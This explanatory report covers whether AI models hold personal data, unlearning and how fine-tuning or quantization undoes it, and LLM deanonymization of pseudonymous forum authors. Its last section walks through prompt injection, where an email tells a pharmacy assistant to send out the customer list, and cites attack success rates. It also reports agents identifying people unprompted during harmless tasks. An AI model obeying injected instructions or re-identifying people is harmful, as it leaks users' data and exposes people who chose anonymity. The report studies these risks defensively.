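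Other authorities were divided. Hamburg could cite its Danish counterpart, which compared a model to a statistical report. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, Baden-Württemberg's authority held in October 2024 that a person may be identifiable even from data coded as numbers. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), a law firm's blog post, takes a third position, that the answer depends on who writes the input and who can see the output. This resembles an attacker model, since a pharmacist who knows the woman's customer number can ask more revealing questions than a stranger, but the same model file can pass from one to the other.

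### The European test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national data protection authorities, considered at Ireland's request whether models trained on personal data are anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that they are not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and that authorities have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone extracts their data directly from the model and an "insignificant" likelihood that a query produces it, whether or not the user intended it.

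Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. This legal test amounts to an attacker model. It covers the cost and time of an attack, the technology available, other information the attacker may have, and who can reach the model. A model that only the pharmacy's employees can use has to withstand less than one that anybody can download. The assessment also has to cover direct access to the model, not only questions typed into the chatbot.

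Suppose the pharmacy trained a model on emails from 100,000 customers, and testers can extract data about ten of them. The average risk is tiny, but the model is not anonymous, because the likelihood of extraction has to be insignificant for each person.

The test is less helpful for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because "insignificant" has no numerical threshold. One authority might disregard a passage that an attacker can expect to extract only after hundreds of thousands of attempts, while another might object that a program can make those attempts unattended. A model that is anonymous today may also stop being so if researchers publish a better attack.

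If a developer trained a model unlawfully but can demonstrate that the model is now anonymous and that using it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim anonymity, and the EDPB expects authorities to examine their documentation before accepting the claim.

The Datenschutzkonferenz, to which Hamburg belongs, adopted a simpler working rule for erasure in its June 2025 guidance. Under this rule, a model normally contains a piece of information at least when the information appeared in both the training data and one of the model's outputs. To use the rule, the woman needs a screenshot of the output, and the pharmacy then searches its old emails.

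The rule can still give the wrong answer. If the chatbot says that a customer called Müller speaks German, the training data may well contain this fact, but the model would probably have given the same answer without it. Because the rule only describes what is normally the case, the pharmacy could try to rebut it, for instance by showing that a model trained without the woman's emails gives the same answer. A model may also contain information that nobody has yet got it to output. The words "at least" allow for this, but the woman would have no screenshot to use as evidence.

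### Song lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

In November 2025, two courts decided a similar question in copyright law. In Munich, the German collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for the words of each song, without web search, and received recognisable versions. The judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), found that the models contained the lyrics. Neither side disputed that OpenAI had trained on them, and the judges considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

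OpenAI objected that a user can provoke almost any output, and demonstrated this with a riddle of 13 small tasks whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The tasks included naming another word for "without breath" and multiplying six by six. The judges replied that GEMA's simple questions were not comparable. The distinction also matters for personal data, because a tester who includes a diagnosis in the question has not extracted it from the model.

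OpenAI also argued that its parameters only reflect patterns learned from all the training data. LG München I held that a model contains a copy of the lyrics if they can be reproduced from it, even if no separate record of them is found inside. The judges compared the model to certain image files that scatter a picture's information throughout the file, and to MP3 files, which discard part of a recording but still count as copies. German law permits some copying for the automated analysis of texts, but the court held that this covers copies made to prepare the training data, not copies that remain in the model.

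A week earlier, on 4 November, the High Court (2025) in London had ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy of its photographs. The judge disagreed. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI*, quotes her as finding that the finished model's weights (its parameters) "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

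The two judgments conflict less than they seem to. According to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, both sides in London agreed that the weights did not store visual information from the training images, so the judge did not have to decide whether they did. In Munich, storage of the training data was the main dispute, and GEMA had outputs to support its case. The London assumption may not hold for every image, because in 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion.

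Both cases may still be open. The case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the Munich dispute as pending at the Higher Regional Court. In London, the judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point in December 2025 (Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*), and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in autumn 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot (Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*), but that case concerns outputs rather than weights.

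Copyright protects the wording of a text, whereas data-protection law covers any information about an identifiable person, whatever the wording. A chatbot that paraphrases the woman's email may reveal her disease without copying a sentence. The Munich ruling therefore does not decide whether a model contains personal data. But its reasoning counts against Hamburg's argument about tokens, because song lyrics are split into tokens just as names are.

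### What erasure could mean

Even if the pharmacy accepts that its model contains the woman's data, it cannot erase the data by setting certain parameters to zero, because her emails may have slightly shifted every parameter in the model. Researchers therefore define erasure, which they call *unlearning*, by comparison with a model that was never trained on the data.

A hospital can remove one patient's data exactly from an average length of stay, and removal from some learned models is almost as simple. In a k-nearest-neighbour model, engineers delete the patient's stored record. A support vector machine separates two classes by a boundary that depends on only some of the training records. If the patient's record is not among them, retraining without it would produce the same boundary.

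Retraining a neural network twice on the same data usually gives different parameters, because training involves random choices. The definition therefore compares probabilities. Let *M* be the training program, *D* the training data, *x* the woman's data and D∖x the rest. A removal procedure *U* achieves *exact unlearning* if

Pr[U(M(D), D, x) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D∖x) ∈ S]

for every set *S* of possible models. In other words, anyone who sees only the resulting model has no way of telling whether the pharmacy removed her data or never used them. Training a new model from scratch without her emails satisfies the definition, but for a large language model this can take months.

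*Approximate unlearning* allows the probabilities to differ. In a survey of unlearning methods, Zhang, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) describe a strict version, *certified removal*, which Guo and colleagues proposed:

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[U(M(D), D, x) ∈ S] / Pr[M(D∖x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε.

This definition closely resembles differential privacy. If the pharmacy trained its model with differential privacy for a small ε, and δ is zero, it can meet the definition by doing nothing, since the model would have been almost as likely without her data. However, the limit weakens with every request. If ε is 0.1 and 50 customers ask for erasure, the permitted factor rises from about 1.1 to e⁵, or about 148. Many methods for language models are also "approximate" in a looser sense, because their developers have not proved any limit.

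### Training in separate shards

Engineers can reduce the computation that exact unlearning requires by preparing for it. Bourtoule and colleagues, whose method Zhang and colleagues describe, divide the training data into blocks, or *shards*, and train a separate model on each. They then combine the models' answers, for instance by taking a vote. Each example can influence only one model, as with the divided spam filters.

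Suppose the hospital divides the 100,000 records for its readmission model into 20 shards of 5,000 and trains a separate model on each. If a patient asks for erasure, the engineers delete her record and retrain only the model for her shard, using the remaining 4,999 records. This takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining on every shard.

The saving shrinks when several patients ask. Each request misses a given shard with probability 19/20, so 20 random requests all miss it with probability (19/20)²⁰ ≈ 0.36. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

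20 × (1 − 0.36) ≈ 13.

Sixty erasure requests affect about 19 of the 20 models. If the hospital retrains the affected model after each request, 20 requests take as much computation as training all 20 models again. Collecting the 20 requests first reduces the number of models to retrain to about 13, but the patients who asked first have to wait.

Engineers can also save each model at intervals during training and return to the last version saved before the deleted record was used. They must then delete every later version, since those may still contain data from that record.

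However, each model learns from only 5 per cent of the records, which may include too few patients from small minorities for it to predict well for them. Sharding therefore suits a hospital with plenty of similar records better than a company that trains one large language model on everything it can find. It also works only if all of a patient's data are in the same shard. The hospital can sort its own files by patient, but web pages about her could be in any shard.

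The Datenschutzkonferenz tells developers to consider erasure in the design phase. It advises them to prefer a model that they can retrain faster after an erasure request, provided it performs well enough.

### Reversing the training

Developers of large language models usually cannot afford to retrain, so researchers have tried to change the finished model. A simple method reverses the sign in the training step:

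θ_new = θ_old + η · ∇L(θ_old; x, y).

The reversed step makes the model worse at predicting the woman's email, whereas training on it had made the model better. It does not undo the original step, because the slope ∇L depends on the current parameters, which thousands of later steps have changed. Too many reversed steps can also ruin the model, so developers usually train it on other texts at the same time.

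A model may stop giving an answer although it still contains the information. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested for this in 2024 by applying unlearning methods to a set of facts, then letting an attacker train the model on some of them. The remaining facts could not be guessed from these, yet the model regained 88 per cent of its original accuracy on them. Unlearning had therefore only made much of the information harder to reach.

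An attacker may not need to train the model to recover erased knowledge, because rounding the model's parameters can undo unlearning. Companies often round parameters to reduce the memory a model needs. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a paper presented in 2025, reports that models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve usefulness retained 21 per cent of the knowledge they should have lost. After rounding to 4 bits per parameter, which allows only 16 different values, they retained 83 per cent. This is probably because these methods change each parameter very little. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.312 to 0.318, for example, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears.

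In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues trained a model to give the same outputs as one that had never seen the unwanted material, but a few steps of further training restored the lost ability. Unlearning held up much better when they added noise to an unlearned model's parameters and then trained it to imitate its outputs from before the noise. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted further training as well as one retrained from scratch, but producing it took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation needed for retraining.

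These experiments mostly removed general knowledge or skills rather than facts about private individuals. An email that the pharmacy used once probably affects the model less than a fact that many websites repeat, so it may be easier to remove. Even so, the results make it unsafe to assume that a model has lost information just because it no longer outputs it.

### Proving that the data are gone

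The Datenschutzkonferenz requires full erasure when the right applies. If the model contains the information, the pharmacy normally has to train a new one without it or use unlearning. If it uses unlearning, it must prove that this worked by showing that nobody can use the model to tell that the data was used in training. The model must therefore resist membership inference, which is a stricter standard than the chatbot no longer mentioning the woman.

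Many methods do not reach it. In 2025, Weijia Shi and colleagues presented MUSE, a benchmark on which they tested eight methods for removing news articles and the Harry Potter books from language models with seven billion parameters. Most methods largely stopped the models from repeating the texts, but only one avoided severely leaking which texts had been in the training data. A method can also go too far. If the model predicts the woman's emails much worse than other customers' emails, an attacker can infer that the pharmacy tried to remove them.

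The requirement can also be too easy to meet. The attack on OLMo 2 missed most of the training documents, although nobody had removed any of them. A pharmacy could therefore leave the model unchanged, run a weak attack on the woman's emails and report success. The authorities need to state which attack the model has to withstand, at what false-positive rate, and whether the attacker may round the parameters or train the model further.

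A fairer test would use invented customers. Before training, the pharmacy writes one email from each of 1,000 invented customers and adds 500 of the emails, chosen at random, to the training data. Later it removes those 500 with the same method it uses for real requests. A tester then guesses, for each of the 1,000 emails, whether the model was trained on it. If the method works, the tester should be right about 500 times, and the count will rarely fall below 470 or rise above 530 by chance. A count of 650 would show that the method has failed.

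Even a result of 500 would show only that this tester found nothing, and Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about failed attacks applies. Exact unlearning is easier to verify because an inspector can examine the procedure instead of the model. With sharding, the inspector checks which shard contained the woman's emails and whether the pharmacy retrained that shard's model without them and deleted the old one.

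### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Even perfect removal may not give the woman what she wants. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, that people confuse removing data from a model with suppressing its outputs. A model that was never trained on certain data can still produce similar content, because it generalises from other data and users supply information in their questions. If the pharmacy removes all the woman's emails, the chatbot may still infer her disease when an employee types in her latest order. It may also have learned about the disease from an email her sister sent.

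Suppressing the output has the opposite weakness, because it leaves the data in the model. If the pharmacy installed a filter that blocks every answer containing the woman's name, someone with access to the parameters could still extract her data, and an ordinary user might get past the filter with a nickname or a misspelling. The filter also needs a record of whom to block, so the pharmacy would have to keep some data about her.

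The Datenschutzkonferenz therefore accepts filters only as an interim solution and states that they are not erasure. It allows them for restriction of processing, a separate right under which the organisation keeps the data but may use them only in limited ways. It also recommends filters for correcting false statements about people. This division is sensible, since a filter may be enough for someone who objects to one wrong answer, but not for someone who fears that the model will be copied.

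Under Hamburg's thesis that the model contains no personal data, a filter on the chatbot's answers can satisfy every request about the model, whereas under the Datenschutzkonferenz's rule the pharmacy may have to spend months retraining. The European Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law from November 2025, contained a compromise for sensitive data such as diagnoses. A developer who found such data in a training set or model would have to remove them. If this took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead keep the data from being used in outputs or reaching third parties. This would spare developers a costly retraining for a single record, but the data would be protected only as long as the developer controlled the model.

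### Weights that anyone can download

Developers who publish a model's weights can no longer replace every copy. A pharmacy that runs a chatbot on its own server can replace the model overnight. If it has published the weights, it can release a corrected version, but the old file remains on the computers of everyone who downloaded it. Some of them will have trained it further, reduced its numerical precision or passed it on under another name. A pharmacy chain that installed the model on 300 laptops at least knows where the copies are, whereas a developer that published the weights may not know who has one. Recipients can also remove any filter.

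The GDPR partly addresses this problem by requiring an organisation that has made personal data public and must erase them to take reasonable steps to inform others who process the data. This helps with recipients who are known and cooperative, but it does not get the file back from anyone else. Pfitzmann's doubt that anyone can take data away from people who already have them applies fully to those other recipients.

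A corrected version can even make the removed data easier to identify. Just as anyone who knows both averages can work out the tenth patient's stay, an attacker with both versions of a model can look for texts that the old one predicts much better than the new one, which are likely to be those the developer removed. This can happen even with exact unlearning, because its definition assumes that the attacker sees only the new model.

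Anyone who wants to publish weights therefore has to deal with objections before training. The German guidance requires developers who must inform people about the collection of their data to give them enough time to exercise their rights before training begins. This waiting period mainly avoids later retraining if the model stays on the pharmacy's own server, but if the pharmacy intends to publish the model, it may be the woman's only chance to keep her emails out of it.

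## Re-identification of pseudonymous authors by language models

Suppose the woman who bought the skin cream also writes in a patient forum under an invented name. Even if the pharmacy removed her emails from its model, a stranger could copy her forum posts into another language model and ask who wrote them. If he succeeds, she loses unlinkability, because he can tell that the forum account and her public profile on a professional network belong to the same person.

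### Unlinkability as a probability

Pfitzmann and Hansen, in *Anon Terminology v0.33*, use the Dresden definition of unlinkability, but also compare what the attacker knows before and after he observes the system. A system preserves the unlinkability of two items *a* and *b* perfectly if

Pr[a and b are related | observations] = Pr[a and b are related].

The right side is the probability that the attacker assigns beforehand, and the left side is the one he assigns afterwards. If they are equal, he can tell no better than before whether the items are related, but he may already have been able to link them. For example, if the woman's sister already knows about the forum account, she learns nothing new from the posts, so the forum preserves unlinkability by this definition even though the sister could already link the woman to the account.

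Forum posts nearly always reveal something about their author, so it is more useful to ask how much. Suppose the attacker knows that the author is one of 1,000 people and has no reason to suspect any of them in particular. The woman's prior probability is 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. He then finds that the posts are 500 times likelier to come from her than from any of the others, perhaps because they mention an unusual job and repeat a spelling mistake from her public profile. This multiplies her odds by 500, and her probability becomes

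500 / (500 + 999) ≈ 0.33.

If he named her now, he would still be wrong two times out of three. A second, independent clue that is 20 times more likely to come from her raises the probability that she is the author to 10,000 / (10,000 + 999), or about 91 per cent. The number of candidates matters just as much, because among a million people the first clue would have raised that probability only to about 1 in 2,000.

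The Datenschutzkonferenz's version of unlinkability concerns the purpose of processing, so processing can satisfy it without satisfying Pfitzmann and Hansen's version. If the forum publishes posts only so that other patients can read them, it keeps to its purpose, but the woman still loses unlinkability in Pfitzmann and Hansen's sense when a stranger identifies her. The pharmacist who checks two orders for a drug interaction also keeps to the purpose, although he links the orders.

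The Datenschutzkonferenz lists anonymisation services and a separate pseudonym for each purpose among its technical measures for unlinkability. These hide the woman's name and internet address, but not what she writes. Pfitzmann and Hansen's terminology has a similar gap, because for most of the text they assume that the attacker learns nothing about the sender from a message's content. They acknowledge in a footnote that content can act as a "side channel", since style, favourite phrases and recurring grammatical errors can link messages. They wrote this in 2010, when using such clues in ordinary prose still took a lot of human work.

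### Inferring personal attributes

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested what language models could infer about people from their ordinary comments. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled eight attributes by hand, including location, age, income and relationship status, which took about 112 hours. They then gave the comments to nine models and asked for up to three guesses per attribute.

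GPT-4, the best of the nine, matched the human label with its first guess in 85.5 per cent of cases and with one of its three guesses in 95.2 per cent. The smallest Llama 2 model reached 51 per cent and the largest 66 per cent. Unlike the models, the human labellers could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine. Nobody checked the labels with the users, so the percentages measure how often the models agreed with the labellers, which is not necessarily how often they were right.

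In one example, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common. The comment names no place, so deleting place names would not remove the clue. When Staab and colleagues ran all the comments through a commercial anonymiser, GPT-4's accuracy for location fell only from 86 to 55 per cent. The anonymiser worked best on attributes that users had stated openly, where accuracy fell from 85 to 44 per cent. Accuracy fell only from 78 to 64 per cent on attributes that the labellers had needed to infer.

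An operator can also design a chatbot to steer a conversation towards such clues. Staab and colleagues simulated this with invented users, whom they told not to reveal their age, sex or home. The chatbot still guessed these details correctly 59 per cent of the time.

A few attributes together can identify a person even when no single one does. Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans.

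### From an account to a name

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested the full process of identifying a person from an online account. To be able to check the results without exposing anyone who wanted to stay anonymous, they chose users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. In the first experiment, they gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each of 338 such accounts. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

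The agent's success depended partly on the search engine, so the researchers built a version that they could study step by step. A language model summarises what each account reveals about its author, and a search finds the most similar profiles. A model then compares the best candidates and gives a confidence score, and the attacker names someone only if the score is above a chosen threshold. *Precision* is the share of named matches that are correct, and *recall* is the share of people with a match whom the attack correctly identifies.

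For comparison, the researchers adapted an older method, with which Narayanan and Shmatikov had matched anonymised Netflix ratings to public film profiles. At a precision of 99 per cent, the two methods had the following recall:

| Task | Candidates | Older method | With language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts across film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
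| Match a Reddit user's older and newer comments | 10,000 | Almost 0% | About a third |

The attack on the film forums used only the users' opinions of films, and almost half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At a precision of 90 per cent, the attack identified 3 per cent of the users with one film in common and 48 per cent of those with ten or more. Each further post can therefore change the odds of a match by another factor.

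In the LinkedIn test, comparing the candidates found by similarity search raised recall from 4.4 per cent, for the search alone, to 45.1 per cent. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator could use the same clues. The models mainly make it cheap enough to investigate thousands of people.

Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on interviews with 125 scientists, which Anthropic had published in partly redacted form. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers judged nine of these names correct but could not fully verify them.

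Later studies found similar results. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reused the Netflix data, but gave the attacker very little information about each person. AI agents identified 79.2 per cent of the people, compared with 56.0 per cent for a classical method. The classical method did much better here than in the Reddit tests, probably because film ratings are already organised in tables.

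### People who have no account to find

In the tests in the table, everyone the attacker looked for had a matching account. In practice, most people on LinkedIn have probably never written on Hacker News, and an attacker who looks for their accounts can only be wrong. Let π be the share of people who have an account to find. Lermen and colleagues calculate

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F).

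Here *T* is the recall, *W* is the share of people with an account for whom the attack names the wrong account, and *F* is the share of people without an account for whom it names an account. Suppose *T* is 45 per cent, *W* is 0.5 per cent and *F* is 1 per cent. If everyone has an account, the precision is 99 per cent. If only one person in a hundred has an account, the precision falls to 31 per cent, and most of the people the attack links to an account did not write its posts.

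The attacker can respond by requiring more confidence before naming anyone. Using the Reddit comments, Lermen and colleagues estimate that a version of their attack would still find 9 per cent of matchable users at 90 per cent precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. They call this conclusion a conjecture. To reach these figures, the attack could name someone for at most about one in a million of the people without a match. The test included only about 5,000 such people, too few to establish an error rate that low even if the attack made no errors on them.

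They also acknowledge that people who link to their own LinkedIn profiles may be less careful about what they reveal than people who want to hide. The attack might therefore find far fewer of the patients in the woman's forum. But low recall does not protect the patients it does find, and a wrong match can also harm someone, for instance if an employer attributes another person's illness to her.

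### Why the model need not have seen her posts

In extraction and membership inference, the attacker uses the model to learn something about a training record. In re-identification, he supplies the text himself. Suppose the woman opens her forum account a year after a developer has finished training a model. None of her posts are in the training data, so removing them would change nothing. Training therefore satisfies differential privacy for her posts with ε = 0, the strictest possible value, and the model also counts as having unlearned them exactly. Neither property prevents the attacker from using the model to identify her.

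Someone can use a language model to re-identify a pseudonymous author because the model has learned from many other people's texts what a hook turn is, which jobs are rare and how people from a certain region write. Differential privacy in training leaves this general knowledge intact, so it does not protect people whose texts are later given to the model.

The experiments fit this argument, although they do not fully separate general ability from memory. Staab and colleagues looked for memorised comments in their data and found only a few common web addresses and quotations. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models were trained on Reddit and Hacker News. But they note that giving the model more time to reason raised recall in the LinkedIn test from 36 to 45 per cent at the highest precision, which memory alone would not explain. At 90 per cent precision, more reasoning made no clear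 difference.

A model can more easily identify an author whose writing it has seen before. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that models named authors from a single text, and did so more often when they were more familiar with the writer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rated itself very familiar with the writers of 34 stories in the test and named 32 of them. Differentially private training might reduce this advantage for little-known writers. But an attacker who suspects a particular person can give the model samples of her writing. The study also found that with additional reasoning, models identified some writers they were only slightly familiar with.

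An unlinkability goal therefore has to specify the published text, the other information an attacker can obtain, and the models and tools he can use, so it cannot be stated as a property of one model. For example, a forum might require that its posts multiply the odds that any given person is the author by at most ten, for an attacker with web search and any model on sale today. If 1,000 candidates were equally likely beforehand, each person's probability would then stay below 1 per cent. The forum could test this with volunteers whose names it knows, although a failed attack would again be only weak evidence that the requirement is met.

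Such a goal also needs a date, because a text that meets it this year may fail next year even if the text hasn't changed. Pfitzmann and Hansen observe that what an attacker can find out depends on the attacker's ability to process information as well as on the information itself. This ability is growing quickly; on Reddit posts, Claude Fable 5.2 named the correct account 14.3 percentage points more often than Opus 5.5.

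### The empty cell for operation

According to the Datenschutzkonferenz's 2025 guidance, AI systems in operation have no unlinkability requirements beyond those that apply equally to other software. The best defence of this view begins with the purpose-based definition of unlinkability. A pharmacy that identifies an anonymous reviewer without a legitimate purpose violates unlinkability whether it uses a language model or a private detective. Limits on who may use data, and for what purpose, apply in both cases.

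The guidance also addresses linking in its section on development, where the Datenschutzkonferenz describes AI systems as very well suited to linking and requires developers to check for unwanted answers to questions outside the system's purpose. If a system in operation outputs more personal data than necessary, the operator has to consider adapting it. The guidance was probably not written for the stranger who copies the woman's posts into a commercial chatbot, and no requirement for the pharmacy's own system would stop him.

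This defends the authorities' view of the legal duty well, but it does not show that the usual measures are enough. Separate databases and separate pseudonyms work well when two records can be linked only through a shared name or number. Suppose the pharmacy removes the names from customers' complaints and lets its staff search them with an agent that can also use the web. An employee asks only for a summary of complaints about the cream. Ko and colleagues found that agents sometimes identified people during harmless tasks without being asked. The summary might therefore name the woman even though the employee had no forbidden purpose and the databases were properly separated.

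A check during development cannot rule out re-identification, because the operator may later add documents, connect a new tool or switch to a more capable model. The entry for the empty cell should therefore also require operators to repeat a linking test after each such change. Under the guidance, operators should already reconsider who may use a system whenever they update its additional data sources, so they could run the test at the same time.

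### What operators, publishers and the law can do

Lermen and colleagues suggest that forum operators limit automated access, detect scraping and restrict bulk downloads. These measures make it harder to search through everyone's posts, but they hardly protect the woman from an acquaintance who reads hers one by one. The pharmacy can disconnect its agent from the web when a task does not require web access, and delete free text that it no longer needs.

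Model providers can monitor for misuse and refuse requests to identify people. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that models refused between 0 and 10.7 per cent of their requests, depending on the provider, and some of these refusals were probably due to other sensitive topics in the comments. Three years later, Fable 5.2 named no author for 6.9 per cent of the documents in *Frontier models need only one text*, often on the grounds that the evidence was insufficient. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably block such attacks, because an attacker can split the work into summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks harmless.

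Publishers of interviews, medical reports or court decisions have the most control, because they can act before the text is public. Rewriting the text in another style does not help much. After two rounds of separate paraphrasing, Opus 5.5 still named an average of 27.5 of the 34 familiar authors. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examined whether a provider could recognise who wrote anonymised requests to its model, and found that rewriting tools had a negligible effect. Earlier tests of such tools may also have been too easy, because they considered only attackers without web search (*AgentDoxx*, 2026).

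Removing facts is more promising than changing the style, but it also removes what readers want to know. Lermen and colleagues mention a study by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, though newer models may do better. Before releasing a collection, a publisher can try to re-identify people in it and withhold the texts where it succeeds, or it can give researchers access under contract. If it needs to publish only statistics, it can add noise to them under differential privacy, which protects the people interviewed because the guarantee then covers the publication itself.

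Authors can test their own drafts for re-identification risk. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) presents an agent that estimates how strongly a text points to its author and suggests safer wording. A writer might replace her exact job with a vaguer description, but she can't edit copies that others have already made of her posts.

The law can apply to companies that link accounts for advertising or recruitment. According to Staab and colleagues, attributes such as location and income are personal data under the GDPR, so a company that infers them from someone's posts needs a legal basis, just as it would if it had asked the person for them.

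Cheaper identification may also extend the reach of data protection law, because EU case law disregards means of identification that take disproportionate effort. A publisher could once have argued that nobody would spend days working out who had given a redacted interview. That argument is much weaker if an agent can do it for a few dollars, and if it fails, the publisher needs a legal basis for publishing the interview.

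## Prompt injection: authenticity and information flow in language-model agents

The agents in the re-identification experiments searched the web and read whatever they found. If an agent can also send emails or change files, reading puts its own user at risk, because a text may contain instructions from somebody else. The user then depends on the authenticity of the instructions. Engineers can check where a model's files came from, but they cannot reliably check where the instructions it reads came from.

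### What a signature on a model proves

Suppose a hospital downloads a language model from a public website. An attacker may have replaced it with something malicious. *Position*, a paper on the supply chain of open models, describes this among other dangers. To rule it out, the publisher signs a fingerprint of the model's files, and the hospital recomputes the fingerprint and checks it against the signature. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source software security foundation, has published a common format for such signatures. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a tool that also lets the hospital enter the signer's expected identity, and the check fails if somebody else signed. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, a public log records each signing, so a publisher can notice if someone signs in its name.

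A valid signature proves that the named publisher issued exactly these files, but it does not prove anything about how the model behaves. If the developer of a traffic-sign model unknowingly trains it on pictures an attacker made to plant a backdoor, and then signs it, the signature is valid and the backdoor still works.

Signing makes tests more useful. A hospital that has tested a model can record its fingerprint and check a year later that it is still running the same one. Someone who uses a chatbot on the provider's server cannot do this, because the provider never sends them the model file.

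### Instructions and documents in one text

Suppose the online pharmacy gives its staff an assistant built on a signed and unaltered model. A pharmacist asks it to summarise the morning's emails. One email, from a stranger, contains a sentence worded as an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. This is prompt injection, and it succeeds if the assistant obeys.

The email can be authentic. The stranger may have sent it under his own name, and the mail server may have confirmed its origin. The assistant's mistake is to treat his sentence as if it came from the pharmacist. Checking the sender of every email therefore does not solve the problem, although it helps to know which emails come from outside.

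The model receives the operator's rules, the pharmacist's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned only from examples how much weight to give them. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", calls this mixture of trusted and untrusted text the "original sin" of language models (Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

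He named the attack after SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and a badly written program pastes them into its own query. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the query before adding the user's input, so that the database never reads the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this remedy does not carry over to prompt injection because ordinary language, unlike a database language, has no grammar that separates commands from data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026).

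Even an assistant that understood language perfectly could not always tell from a sentence alone whether to obey it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that a message is not inherently an instruction or data. If the pharmacist says "do whatever our supplier asks in her email", following the supplier's requests becomes part of a legitimate task. Whether the assistant should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and on what the pharmacist has delegated to that person.

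### Training the model to rank its sources

One answer is to train the model to give some sources precedence over others. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* ranks the system message (the operator's rules) first, followed by the user, earlier conversation and tool results. An email counts as a tool result because the assistant fetches it with a tool. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the method to work from 2024, in which researchers trained GPT-3.5 on invented conflicts between three levels. For example, if the operator forbids sharing customer data and an email asks for it, the training rewards the answer that follows the operator.

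This training helps. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-5-Mini with additional hierarchy training reached the top score on an internal collection of injection attacks. But the collection was fixed, and real attackers can adapt. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study in which Milad Nasr and others designed attacks specifically for twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Adding more training examples may not help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

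A low success rate per attempt also gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. In tests on coding tasks that Narisetty and colleagues cite, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent chance of 4.7 per cent, at least one in a hundred would succeed with probability

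1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

The measured figure is lower, probably because some of the tests were much harder for the attacker than others. For the next version, Opus 4.6, results depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment all failed. Against an agent that operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. With those safeguards, the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was still 57.1 per cent. Models have improved since, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model up to then on an external injection benchmark.

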